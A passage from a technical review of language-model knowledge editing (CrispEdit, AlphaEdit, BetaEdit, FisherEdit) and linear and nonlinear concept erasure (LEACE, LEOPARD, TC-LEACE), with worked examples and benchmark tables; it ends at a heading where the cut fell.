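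Nearly all of this depends on the normalisation, which uses a running mean and standard deviation for each coordinate, updated as edits accumulate. Averaged over three models, efficacy fell from 84.5 to 36.2 per cent without normalisation, and to 1.1 per cent when the running values stayed fixed. Gu and colleagues argue that normalising whitens the hidden vectors and so replaces MEMIT's stored covariance matrix. This theory supports the normalisation much less well than the experiments do, because dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation leaves the correlations between coordinates in place, and the formula uses the original vectors in H.

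### CrispEdit: gradient steps in directions that do little harm

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi et al., 2026) reverses the order, using linear algebra to determine the permitted directions before gradient descent finds the edit within them. The aim is to minimise the loss on the new facts while barely changing the model's performance on ordinary text. For a small weight change δ, the method approximates the harm to that performance by ½δᵀGδ, where the matrix G describes curvature, or how quickly the harm grows in each direction. Directions with low curvature are fairly safe, so CrispEdit projects every gradient step onto them.

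A language model's G is far too large to store, so CrispEdit approximates it for each layer with two smaller matrices, one for how strongly ordinary text uses each direction of the layer's input and the other for how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction of the layer's output. The curvature for a pair of input and output directions is approximately the product of the two values. The method rotates the gradient into these directions, sets the entries with high products to zero and rotates the result back.

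Suppose a layer has two inputs with usage values of 0.9 and 0.1, and two outputs with sensitivities of 1 and 0.01. The four weights then have curvatures of 0.9, 0.1, 0.009 and 0.001. With a threshold of 0.2, CrispEdit freezes only the first weight. An AlphaEdit-style projection that protects the first input would freeze both weights attached to it, even though the second output hardly matters. Ikram and colleagues prove that every update in the exact null space of the protected keys has zero curvature, but an update with zero curvature need not lie in that null space. CrispEdit can therefore change a layer's output for an old key if later layers make little use of the change. But its protection is only approximate, because curvature describes small changes and can shift as the weights move.

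Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and let the model generate its answers freely, and a language model judged them. The table gives efficacy with and without a question-answering context around the prompt. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks after the ZsRE edits. Adam-NSCL also projects gradient steps, but bases the projection only on the layer's inputs. CrispEdit-Seq applies the edits in successive batches.

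| Method | ZsRE (%) | WikiBigEdit (%) | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1 / 2.9 | 9.3 / 16.4 | 64.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.8 / 9.9 | 23.3 / 4.2 | 51.2 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6 / 1.9 | 13.6 / 3.4 | 46.2 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5 / 25.2 | 50.4 / 16.7 | 64.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 / 48.1 | 72.9 / 73.9 | 46.5 |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 / 22.7 | 59.2 / 55.4 | 64.2 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5 / 57.4 | 77.0 / 28.4 | 63.8 |
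| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1 / 72.8 | 66.7 / 40.8 | 63.5 |

CrispEdit had the highest efficacy with a context and kept general ability almost intact. Without a context, AlphaEdit did much better than CrispEdit on WikiBigEdit but reduced general ability. UltraEdit preserved general ability but wrote far fewer ZsRE facts than its own tests suggest. Ikram and colleagues attribute such gaps to teacher forcing, which reveals even the length of the correct answer. In separate tests on CounterFact, Yang and colleagues, who developed FisherEdit, measured 52.4 per cent efficacy for UltraEdit in LLaMA-3-8B and 99.8 per cent for AlphaEdit.

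The weak result for Adam-NSCL shows that projecting the gradient does not help by itself, and that the choice of directions matters. In CrispEdit, removing the projection greatly reduced general ability, while estimating the curvature from only 100 text samples was enough to preserve it. Part of CrispEdit's higher efficacy may come from editing five layers, while LocFT-BF edits only one. The comparison does not test facts closely related to the edited ones, so it does not show how specific the edits are.

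CrispEdit-Seq also doesn't need to store old examples. After each batch, it adds the new facts' contribution to the two small matrices for each layer. Like AlphaEdit's matrix of earlier keys, these matrices stay the same size however many edits arrive. The model retained earlier edits without training on them again, so depth-first training need not fail if each new batch avoids the directions that matter to earlier batches.

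## Does removing linear information remove the concept?

If class A consists of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both classes have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE, which equalises class means, changes nothing. But the product of the coordinates is 1 for class A and −1 for class B, so any probe that can multiply them separates the classes perfectly. A feed-forward block can also separate them with two ReLU neurons, one receiving x₁ + x₂ and the other −x₁ − x₂. Their outputs add up to |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 for class A and 0 for class B.

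A linear edit could have hidden the class here by keeping only the first coordinate. One member of each class would then be at 1 and the other at −1, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell the classes apart. LEACE doesn't make this edit because linear guardedness doesn't require it. The covariance formula in *MANCE* deletes the two directions in which the class covariances differ most, (1, 1) and (1, −1), which leaves nothing of the representation.

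LEACE can also make linearly encoded information nonlinear instead of removing it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example with two points in each class. A straight line separates the classes before the edit, and a curve still separates them afterwards.

### Gender in debiased word vectors

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) tested two ways of removing gender from word embeddings. The projection by Bolukbasi and colleagues deletes a gender direction from vectors that are already trained. GN-GloVe uses gradient descent to train new vectors with most of the gender information in the last coordinate, which the user can then drop.

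Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words whose original vectors leaned most towards "he" or "she", excluding words that are gendered by definition, and used a clustering algorithm to sort their edited vectors into two groups without labels. The groups matched the words' original leanings 92.5 per cent of the time after the projection and 85.6 per cent after GN-GloVe, compared with nearly 100 per cent for unedited vectors. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words to predict the original leaning from the edited vector, and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9 per cent after the projection and 96.5 per cent after GN-GloVe.

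Both edits changed how close each word was to "he" and "she" but barely changed how close it was to other words. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to explicitly female words than to explicitly male ones, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn a bias from these groupings without using the gender direction.

These experiments do not separate linear from nonlinear information, because neither edit equalised the class means. Ravfogel and colleagues later found that a linear classifier could still recover gender after a similar projection. A test for nonlinear information has to start from vectors that LEACE has already edited.

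### What nonlinear probes find after LEACE

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, ran such a test on the biographies used in earlier erasure experiments. They trained a new neural network to predict gender from BERT vectors edited with LEACE. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 99.4 per cent before the edit and 53.5 per cent for always guessing the same gender.

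The result holds for images too. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* applied LEACE to face images from four encoders, using 85 attribute pairs, each with a task attribute and an attribute to hide. On new images, a linear probe for the hidden attribute had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. A nonlinear probe reached 0.863 to 0.903.

How much of a concept survives linear erasure depends on the concept. *MANCE* describes sycophancy as a concept that linear erasers already remove, while gender is the hardest of its three text concepts. LEACE brought a nonlinear probe's accuracy to within half a percentage point of a constant guess in only five of the paper's 39 language-model settings. That threshold is strict, because with 2,400 test examples chance alone can easily shift accuracy by a full point, but chance cannot explain an average leakage of about 19 points.

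### Matching whole distributions

To stop every probe, an eraser must give the classes the same distribution as well as the same mean. Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, measures how far apart two distributions are by the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B.

The similarity of two points falls with the distance between them. If it is exp(−distance²/4), each point in the four-point example has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.14 to the other member of its class and 0.37 to each member of the other class. The average similarity is 0.57 within each class and 0.37 between the classes, so the squared discrepancy is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40. Removing the second coordinate makes all three averages equal, which reduces the discrepancy to zero.

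LEOPARD uses gradient descent to find an orthogonal projection that makes this discrepancy small. The editor chooses how many dimensions to keep. A penalty keeps the matrix close to a projection during the search, and an eigenvector calculation then replaces it with the nearest exact projection. Strong linear signals were hard to remove with gradient descent alone, so the better version starts with an orthogonal form of LEACE.

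Saillenfest and Lemberger compared LEOPARD with FaRM and KRaM, which train neural networks to erase a concept by spreading out the vectors within each class. They used three datasets: GloVe word vectors, the biographies, and tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English in style. The first number in each cell is a new nonlinear probe's accuracy on the erased concept. The second measures how much other information remains, using agreement with human ratings of word similarity for GloVe, accuracy on professions for the biographies, and accuracy on sentiment for the tweets.

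| Method | Words: gender / similarity | Biographies: gender / profession | Tweets: style / sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 / 0.70 | 99.4 / 80.0 | 88.0 / 75.8 |
| LEACE | 96.3 / 0.69 | 98.6 / 79.8 | 84.5 / 75.7 |
| FaRM | 52.7 / 0.57 | 58.8 / 55.6 | 53.7 / 73.9 |
| KRaM | 53.7 / 0.58 | 56.4 / 51.4 | 53.7 / 73.9 |
| LEACE, then LEOPARD | 51.8 / 0.64 | 55.9 / 65.5 | 57.2 / 70.2 |
| Constant guess | 50.0 / – | 53.5 / 33.5 | 50.0 / – |

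LEACE preserved nearly all the information in the representations, including information about the concept. The trained methods hid the concept far better, but on the biographies they lowered profession accuracy by 14 to 29 points. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, because professions differ in their share of women. On the tweets, which have a balanced mix of styles and sentiments, accuracy fell by only two to six points.

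LEOPARD kept 125 of 300 dimensions for the words and 150 of 768 for the biographies, but only 15 of 300 for the tweets. A linear map can hide a curved pattern only by deleting every dimension the pattern occupies. This may explain why the two neural networks did better on the tweets.

### When perfect erasure is possible

A constant output hides any concept perfectly, but it also removes all other information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* determines how much other information can be kept when the concept is perfectly erased, for a finite set of representations in which no two classes share a vector. Let X be the original representation, A the concept and Z the edited representation. The leakage is the mutual information I(Z; A), the number of bits of information Z contains about A, and the utility is I(Z; X).

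Some utility can survive perfect erasure whenever there are more possible representations than concept values. The upper limit follows from an identity:

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A) − I(Z; A | X).

Perfect erasure makes I(Z; A) zero. The last term is also zero, because the eraser computes Z from X alone and so cannot add information about A. This leaves I(Z; X | A), which is at most H(X | A), the uncertainty about X once the class is known. Since X determines A, this limit equals H(X) − H(A), so in principle perfect erasure need not remove more information than the concept itself contains. In the four-point example, with equally likely points, X carries two bits and the class carries one. Keeping only the first coordinate preserves one bit, which is the limit.

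The proposed eraser reaches the limit when the representations in each class have the same list of probabilities. It pairs each vector in one class with an equally likely vector in the other and sends both to the same output. Suppose instead that (1, −1) makes up three quarters of class B. Keeping only the first coordinate would no longer hide the class, because the value 1 would be more common in B. An eraser can hide the class perfectly again by randomly sending a third of the (1, −1) cases to the other output, but this preserves only 0.66 bits, compared with a limit of 0.91.

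The limit is measured in bits, whether or not a network can use them. If all vectors are equally likely, any one-to-one pairing reaches it, including one that gives a nurse's biography the same output as a random lawyer's. The eraser must also determine each new vector's class to apply the right pairing, and with real embeddings it must estimate the distributions from samples. In experiments on GloVe vectors and GPT-4 embeddings of online comments, the eraser leaked less than FaRM and KRaM at a similar utility, but it did not reach the theoretical ideal.

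### Leakage within a task label

Even perfect erasure protects an attribute only from an observer who sees only the edited representation. In the four-point example, if an editor keeps the first coordinate and an observer learns the second from another source, the observer can multiply the two and recover the class with certainty. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* calls this conditional leakage and shows that it is unavoidable in a useful representation if the hidden attribute is associated with the task.

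In its main example, a hospital shares embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. In the dataset, 88 per cent of images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of those without.

Suppose a linear probe's score, computed from the embeddings, carries no information about the tube once the diagnosis is known. Its average is then g₁ for patients with pneumothorax and g₀ for patients without it, whether or not they have a tube. The average is 0.88g₁ + 0.12g₀ over all images with a tube and 0.11g₁ + 0.89g₀ over all images without one, a difference of 0.77(g₁ − g₀). Global linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀, and the score's average no longer depends on the diagnosis. A score that still helps to detect pneumothorax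 must therefore differ between patients with and without a tube who have the same diagnosis.

The proof extends from averages to whole distributions. If the embeddings are independent of the tube, the probability that a score falls in any given range must be the same with and without a tube. The same subtraction shows that this probability is the same for both diagnoses, so the score carries no information about pneumothorax. This holds for any eraser, whether it comes from a formula or from gradient descent. SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that preserves the linear task signal, leaks information about the tube within diagnoses for the same reason.

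Linear erasure can itself add information about a concept that a nonlinear classifier can recover. Suppose a score is 1 for images with pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, and the eraser equalises the average scores of images with and without a tube by subtracting 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. Those images now score 0.23 or −0.77, while images without a tube still score 0 or 1, so a nonlinear classifier can use the score to identify every image with a tube.

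| Patient | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| No pneumothorax, tube | 0 | −0.77 |
| No pneumothorax, no tube | 0 | 0 |

Both groups now average 0.11, but anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell directly from the score whether a patient has a tube. The edit also hurts task performance, because treated patients with pneumothorax now score almost the same as patients with neither pneumothorax nor a tube.

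The experiment on 19,237 X-rays supports this. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the embeddings detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.804. Since the diagnosis alone gives 0.886, someone running a standard audit would conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing more. But as the table shows, an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. TC-LEACE, the paper's alternative formula, removes the tube's covariance with the features separately within each diagnosis and leaves in place whatever the diagnosis itself reveals.

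| AUROC on new X-rays | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube within a diagnosis, stronger attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear classifier | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

TC-LEACE recovered about three quarters of the linear accuracy that LEACE had lost, and leakage within diagnoses hardly changed. Nonlinear attackers could still recover a lot of information about the concept.

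Another defence subtracts from each embedding the part that the tube label predicts, which is the same calculation as oracle LEACE. This made the label easier for a nonlinear attacker to recover, raising its AUROC within diagnoses by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unedited embeddings across three encoders. Because the subtraction depends on each image's own label, it can add information about that label to the embedding, as in the example of the shifted scores.

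Conditional leakage matters most when the task and the attribute are strongly associated. Most of the face attributes were weakly associated with the task, and for those the leakage was mainly ordinary nonlinear information. With one encoder, a linear attacker given the task label reached an average AUROC of 0.579, while the stronger attacker reached 0.900.

### The gap between fitting data and new data

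LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute its means and covariances. In the experiments on X-rays and faces, a linear probe trained and tested on that data always had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The guarantee makes this result certain whatever the embeddings contain, so it isn't evidence of how well LEACE works on new data.

The gap comes from estimation error. LEACE deletes an estimated difference between class means, which differs slightly from the true one in every dimension. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* argues that, for a strong signal in whitened coordinates, the squared length of the remaining difference grows with d/n (dimensions divided by fitting examples) and does not depend on the original signal's strength.

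For two equally common classes, the squared length of the remaining difference is roughly 4d/n. The face experiments had d = 768 dimensions and n ≈ 93,000 fitting images, so the remaining difference is about 0.18 standard deviations. The best linear probe would then have an AUROC of about 0.55, close to the measured range of 0.538 to 0.554. The match is partly luck, since many of the attributes are unbalanced and a real attacker must learn the direction from limited data.

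Erasure is least reliable for small groups. TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. Among new images without pneumothorax, a linear attacker detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.651, slightly more than the 0.608 after ordinary LEACE. When the researchers instead fitted TC-LEACE on the embeddings to be released, linear attackers had AUROCs of 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses. TC-LEACE can therefore remove most of the linear information from a fixed dataset, but editing future inputs requires many more examples than dimensions.

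### Do later layers read the concept linearly?

Defenders of linear erasure object that a nonlinear probe is an unfair test. The probe is trained on edited vectors with labels for the concept, while the later layers of a frozen model were trained on unedited vectors and may be unable to use the information that remains. If those layers extract the concept linearly, removing its linear part is enough to keep them from using it.

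Removing linear information about a concept prevents a linear classifier trained on the embeddings from using that concept. The same is nearly true at the last layer of a language model, where typically only a normalisation and one matrix separate the representation from the scores for the next token. When Holstege and colleagues applied LEACE there in Llama 2 7B, the model's choice between "he" and "she" largely stopped depending on a profession's stereotype.

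Further back in the network, the evidence is mixed. Erasing part of speech from every layer raised the loss of several language models. This suggests that the models could not recover the missing linear information from nonlinear traces, though other damage caused some of the rise. But in the astronomy model, a single attention sub-layer made the erased measure almost fully readable again. The matrix multiplication at the start of each block does not rule out such recovery, since the two neurons in the four-point example also start with one and together still recover the class.

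The defence is weakest when someone trains a new nonlinear model on the edited vectors. After LEACE, the linear classifier's scores for pneumothorax only weakly predicted whether an X-ray showed a tube (AUROC 0.569). The nonlinear classifier's scores predicted tubes with an AUROC of 0.880, about as well as they predicted pneumothorax, although it was not trained to detect tubes. LEACE had hidden the association between tube and diagnosis from linear models without removing it.

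The remaining traces are not always hard to find. Saillenfest and Lemberger measured how hard it is to recover labels with a probe by the length of the code needed to transmit those labels to someone who has the vectors. For gender in the biographies, LEACE raised the code length from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits, while FaRM raised it to 236.9.

### Probes that the eraser has not met

Gradient training does not guarantee better protection against new probes. A nonlinear classifier recovered more gender information after GN-GloVe than after the simple projection. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained BERT against an adversary, a new linear classifier recovered gender almost perfectly. IGBP repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves the representations towards its decision boundary, but *MANCE* reports that it still left an average leakage of 11.5 points. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that the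 protection from kernel erasure also does not transfer from one kind of adversary to another.

LEOPARD, FaRM and KRaM do much better, and none of them trains against a particular probe. LEOPARD has the further advantage that its edit is a projection, so no probe can recover information that was only in the dimensions it deletes. FaRM and KRaM apply neural networks that can remain close to invertible, so a strong enough probe might undo part of the edit.

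The tests behind these results were not very demanding. Saillenfest and Lemberger trained each probe for at most 20 passes through the 10,777 training word vectors, in batches of 512 and with a small step size, so each probe received at most about 440 updates. The same kind of probe easily detected gender after LEACE, so the trained erasers do have an advantage, but a stronger probe might detect more gender information than the table shows.

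## Does a projection protect everything else?

A projection can stop an edit from disturbing a protected vector, but the drawback grows steeply when the edited vector points in nearly the same direction as the protected one. The two vectors are keys in factual editing, and in concept erasure they are the direction of the concept and the direction of a task the editor wants to keep.

### The angle between two keys

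Suppose an editor wants the output for a key k to change by e while the output for a protected key p stays the same. The update can then act only on the part of k at right angles to p. This part has length |k| sin θ, where θ is the angle between the two keys, so the smallest update that makes the full change has size

e / (|k| sin θ).

In the running example, e is 2, and the new key (1, 1) has length √2 and lies at 45 degrees to the protected key (1, 0), so the update has size 2. If the angle were 5 degrees, the update would have size 16. The last column of the table shows how much of the intended change remains if the editor adds AlphaEdit's size penalty at its published weight of one.

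| Angle between the keys | Size of the exact update | Change achieved with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1.4 | 67% |
| 45° | 2.0 | 50% |
| 20° | 4.1 | 19% |
| 5° | 16.2 | 1.5% |
| 1° | 81.0 | 0.06% |

The editor therefore has to choose between a very large update and an edit that hardly works. A large update leaves the output for p unchanged but disrupts the outputs for other keys. If k and p are 5 degrees apart, an edit meant to change the output for k by 2 would change the output by 23 for a third key of the same length as k, in the same plane and at right angles to p. Least-squares methods such as UCE avoid the large update by letting the protected output change.

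With many protected keys, θ is the angle between k and the space they span, and adding a key can shrink this angle but never widen it. Verma and colleagues therefore warn that AlphaEdit's projection can weaken an edit whose key has a large component along the directions where existing keys are most concentrated.

### BetaEdit: the null space is usually empty

AlphaEdit's guarantee requires an exact null space. Liu and colleagues, who developed BetaEdit, point out that the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ usually has full rank, so no direction is orthogonal to every protected key. *LOKI* (2026) also notes that the matrix can have full rank. With 100,000 sampled keys, every direction overlaps at least slightly with some key. AlphaEdit can treat some directions as free only because it applies a cut-off, which Liu and colleagues give as 0.02.

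The cut-off limits the damage only in proportion to the size of the update. If every permitted direction has an eigenvalue below τ, then

‖ΔK₀‖ ≤ √τ × ‖Δ‖.

For example, suppose K₀K₀ᵀ is diagonal with entries 9 and 0.01. The second direction passes the cut-off, so the projection allows updates along it. An update of (0, 2) changes the protected outputs by 0.2 in total, and an update of (0, 16.2), the size needed at 5 degrees, changes them by 1.6.

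Liu and colleagues measured this disturbance, which they call knowledge leakage, over 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LLaMA3-8B. Leakage grew steadily under AlphaEdit and was often higher than under MEMIT, which has no projection. The likely reason is that MEMIT penalises changes to the old outputs directly, while AlphaEdit drops that penalty because an exact projection would make it unnecessary.

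### Why a record of past edits keeps the total change smaller

By the same inequality, leakage after many edits depends on the size of their sum. Liu and colleagues prove a theorem about this sum for MEMIT-style updates. They compare the update

Δₜ = rₜkₜᵀ(kₜkₜᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹,

where rₜ is the change that edit t should make, with a version that also adds kₛkₛᵀ to the bracket for every earlier edit s. If no two updates conflict, the version with the record of past edits produces a smaller total change. Two updates conflict if the sum of the products of their matching entries is negative, which means that they partly cancel.

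A small example shows why. Suppose λK₀K₀ᵀ is the identity matrix, and two edits with keys (1, 0) and (1, 1) each have a target change of 1. The first update is (0.5, 0). Without a record of the first key, the second update is (0.33, 0.33), and the sum of the two has length 0.90. With the record, the second update is (0.2, 0.4), which overlaps less with the first, and the sum has length 0.81. The second edit also changes the output for the first key by 0.2 instead of 0.33.

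The theorem can fail without its assumption. If the second edit requires a change of −1, the two updates partly cancel without the record, and their sum has length 0.37. With the record, the sum has length 0.50, so here the record makes the total change larger. Liu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when each edit has a different subject. It fails when edits share a subject, or when the editor takes the key from the last token of the prompt, which is often a common word such as "is". With last-token keys, BetaEdit's efficacy in LLaMA3 was 54.7 per cent after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. With subject keys, its efficacy after 2,000 edits was 95.6 per cent with the record and zero without it.

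Making each update smaller did not work as well. Liu and colleagues doubled MEMIT's penalty on changing old associations, replaced the recorded keys with keys from random other edits, and tried RECT, which keeps only the largest entries of an update. All three slowed the growth of the total change somewhat but noticeably reduced editing performance.

### BetaEdit after 10,000 edits

BetaEdit makes two changes to AlphaEdit. It restores the penalty on changes to the protected outputs, and it adds the keys of past edits to the matrix that determines the projection. BetaEdit recomputes the projection once every 1,000 edits, because doing so after every edit would be slow.

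Liu and colleagues applied CounterFact edits one at a time, which is harder than the batches of 100 in AlphaEdit's original tests. All the methods in the table kept a record of past edits. The first number is efficacy and the second is specificity. Both use the strict measure, which requires the right answer to be the model's most probable one.

| CounterFact (%) | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-4B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
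| MEMIT, 5,000 edits | 87.1 / 14.4 | 85.3 / 8.1 | 74.5 / 7.6 |
| AlphaEdit, 5,000 edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95.9 / 6.9 |
| BetaEdit, 5,000 edits | 89.0 / 15.1 | 90.3 / 8.0 | 96.6 / 6.8 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 27.2 / 2.3 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 82.6 / 3.9 |
| BetaEdit, 10,000 edits | 73.2 / 10.2 | 78.5 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 4.1 |

BetaEdit was the only method that still worked in all three models after 10,000 edits. It preserved general ability well, with LLaMA3's MMLU score falling from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000. It preserved neighbouring facts much less well. LLaMA3's specificity was 21.8 per cent before editing and fell by more than half, while Qwen3's was 14.0 per cent and fell by almost three quarters.

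The ablations show that both changes matter in long runs. Removing either one reduced efficacy on CounterFact to zero by 5,000 edits in LLaMA3 and Qwen3, but barely lowered it in GPT-J. The penalty also needs a suitable weight. With a weight of 0 or 10, LLaMA3 collapsed within 5,000 edits, and with a weight of 10,000, the penalty protected old knowledge but blocked many new facts.

One comparison in these results counts against AlphaEdit's original projection. Without past edits in its projection, BetaEdit still has the original projection, the penalty and the record, but it failed in LLaMA3 at 5,000 edits. MEMIT, which has the penalty and the record but no projection, had an efficacy of 87.1 per cent. The two probably used different penalty weights, so the projection may not have caused the failure, but it clearly did not prevent it. Projecting away from past edits has better support, because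 adding it to MEMIT and two similar methods kept all three working through 10,000 edits.

### FisherEdit: how much the projector contributes

FisherEdit (Yang et al.) found that AlphaEdit's projection matrix is close to the identity matrix. In one layer of Llama-3-8B, the projection deletes only the few dozen directions that exceed the cut-off and leaves the rest unchanged. Most edit keys are therefore nearly at right angles to the deleted directions, and the projection barely changes their updates.

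A projection that is close to the identity could still matter if the few directions it deletes are the important ones. To test this, Yang and colleagues ran AlphaEdit with and without the projection at many strengths of the size penalty. The two versions had almost the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity over most of this range.

Next they lowered the cut-off, so the projection deleted more directions. Specificity improved, but efficacy and generalisation fell sharply. The angle calculation predicts this result. As the protected space grows, the angle between it and a new key shrinks, and with a size penalty, less of the edit takes effect.

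The strength of the size penalty made the largest difference. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as editing went on, and editing failed. At 0.0001 they had large spikes, and from 0.001 up they stayed bounded. With too weak a penalty, the formula can make huge updates to separate keys that barely differ. Once the penalty is strong enough to prevent this, its exact value matters little. Between 0.001 and 1, AlphaEdit's average score on CounterFact varied by 0.8 points in Llama, 1.6 in Qwen2.5 and 0.4 in Olmo 3.

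Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the projection has some effect, although they conclude that it contributes little. One of their ablations uses no projection and an equal penalty of 0.001 on every weight, which should make it the same as AlphaEdit without its projector. In Llama, this ablation had a specificity of 72.2 per cent, compared with 75.0 for AlphaEdit at the same penalty strength. The difference is much larger than the variation they found between random seeds, which was about 0.3 points for AlphaEdit, though each figure comes from a single run.

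### A separate penalty for each weight

FisherEdit drops the projection and penalises changes to each weight according to how much the model's predictions depend on it. The measure of dependence is the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss for each of 1,000 MMLU questions, squared the gradient for every weight and averaged the squares. FisherEdit then minimises

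‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ Δᵢⱼ²,

where R is the change needed for the new facts, Kₚ holds the keys of past edits and Fᵢⱼ is the Fisher value of the weight in row i and column j. For small edits, the sum in the last term is roughly proportional to the change in the model's predictions, provided that the effects of different weights do not interact.

The problem is still quadratic, and each row of the update has its own solution:

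δᵢ = rᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹,

where rᵢ is row i of R, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix that contains the Fisher values for that row. MEMIT uses one matrix of old keys for every row, so it protects an input equally whichever output it affects. FisherEdit can treat the outputs differently. Suppose the key (1, 1) should change two outputs by 2 each, with penalties of 9 and 1 on the first output's weights and 1 and 9 on the second's. The update is then about (0.11, 0.95) for the first output and (0.95, 0.11) for the second.

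The table gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity after about 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. These scores use the lenient measure, which only compares the probabilities of two answers.

| CounterFact (%) | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 48.0 / 47.6 / 52.5 | 64.2 / 62.4 / 55.9 | 71.4 / 69.5 / 55.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.8 / 90.2 / 73.3 | 100.0 / 64.2 / 66.4 | 99.5 / 75.8 / 72.8 |
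| FisherEdit | 99.9 / 90.9 / 75.7 | 99.9 / 71.1 / 66.7 | 99.4 / 79.5 / 73.3 |

FisherEdit does outperform AlphaEdit, but only slightly and mostly in generalisation. When Yang and colleagues reshuffled the edits in Llama three times, FisherEdit led by 2.5 points on generalisation and 0.2 on specificity. Replacing the largest 1 per cent of the Fisher values with the median removed about half of FisherEdit's gain in specificity over an equal penalty, which shows that these values carry useful information. FisherEdit also kept Llama's scores stable on six general tasks, while AlphaEdit's scores fell noticeably on a programming test and on graduate-level science questions.

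Neither method protects other facts about the edited subject well. On the Ripple benchmark, which tests such facts, specificity in Olmo was 33.4 per cent for AlphaEdit and 42.3 per cent for FisherEdit. RLEdit scored 82.6 per cent, but it wrote only 6.9 per cent of the new facts, so its score is probably close to that of the unedited model. When two questions begin with the same name, the angle between their keys at that name is zero, because each key depends only on the text up to that point. A weight change then alters the output at that name equally for both questions, and only a well-chosen value vector can keep the answer to the unedited question intact.

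### How far the two diagnoses agree

Liu et al. and Yang et al. both find that AlphaEdit's projection does not provide the protection its proof describes. A full-rank matrix has no exact null space, and a cut-off that leaves room to edit treats almost every direction as free to change. Both groups also find that editing fails when the weights change too much. Their methods restore a penalty to make up for the weak projection and keep a record of past edits.

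The two papers disagree about whether to keep a projection, but they tested different projections in runs of different lengths. Yang and colleagues removed a projection that protects only sampled text, in runs of 1,000 edits. BetaEdit's projection also covers past edits, and its benefit appeared in runs of 5,000 and 10,000 edits. As edits accumulate, more of the directions that new edits would use rise above the cut-off, so BetaEdit's projection should move further from the identity. Yang and colleagues did not include BetaEdit among their twelve baselines. On present evidence, the original projection adds little in short runs, and a projection that covers past edits can prevent collapse in long ones.

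### Operations that undo a projection

Even an exact projection protects a key only if no later step moves the update out of the permitted space. *ManiEdit* (2026) projects each new key away from the keys of past edits, then multiplies the result by the inverse of a covariance matrix. Suppose the past key is (1, 0), the projected new key is (0, 1), and the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Multiplying (0, 1) by the inverse gives (−0.67, 1.33), which is no longer at right angles to the past key. In the experiments, the projection still reduced interference with past edits about thirtyfold, because the covariance matrix mixed the past keys with other directions only slightly.

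Merging edits from several organisations can have a larger effect. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) divided 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among editors who each used AlphaEdit, then combined the updates with an existing method that multiplies each one by a matrix of weights. Each separate update lay almost entirely within the permitted space, but about 14 per cent of the merged update, by size, lay outside it. Efficacy fell from 97.1 per cent when all the edits were made in one place to 79.7 per cent after merging, and specificity fell from 64.4 to 60.2 per cent.

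A plain average of the updates would have stayed within the permitted space, because scaling an update does not change its direction. Sugawara and Okada instead derive matrix weights that match AlphaEdit's formula. If each editor solves for one update from the same model, the merged update is exactly the one AlphaEdit would have computed from all the edits together. In practice, edits to lower layers change the keys in higher ones, so the match is approximate.

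### Erasing a concept that overlaps with a task

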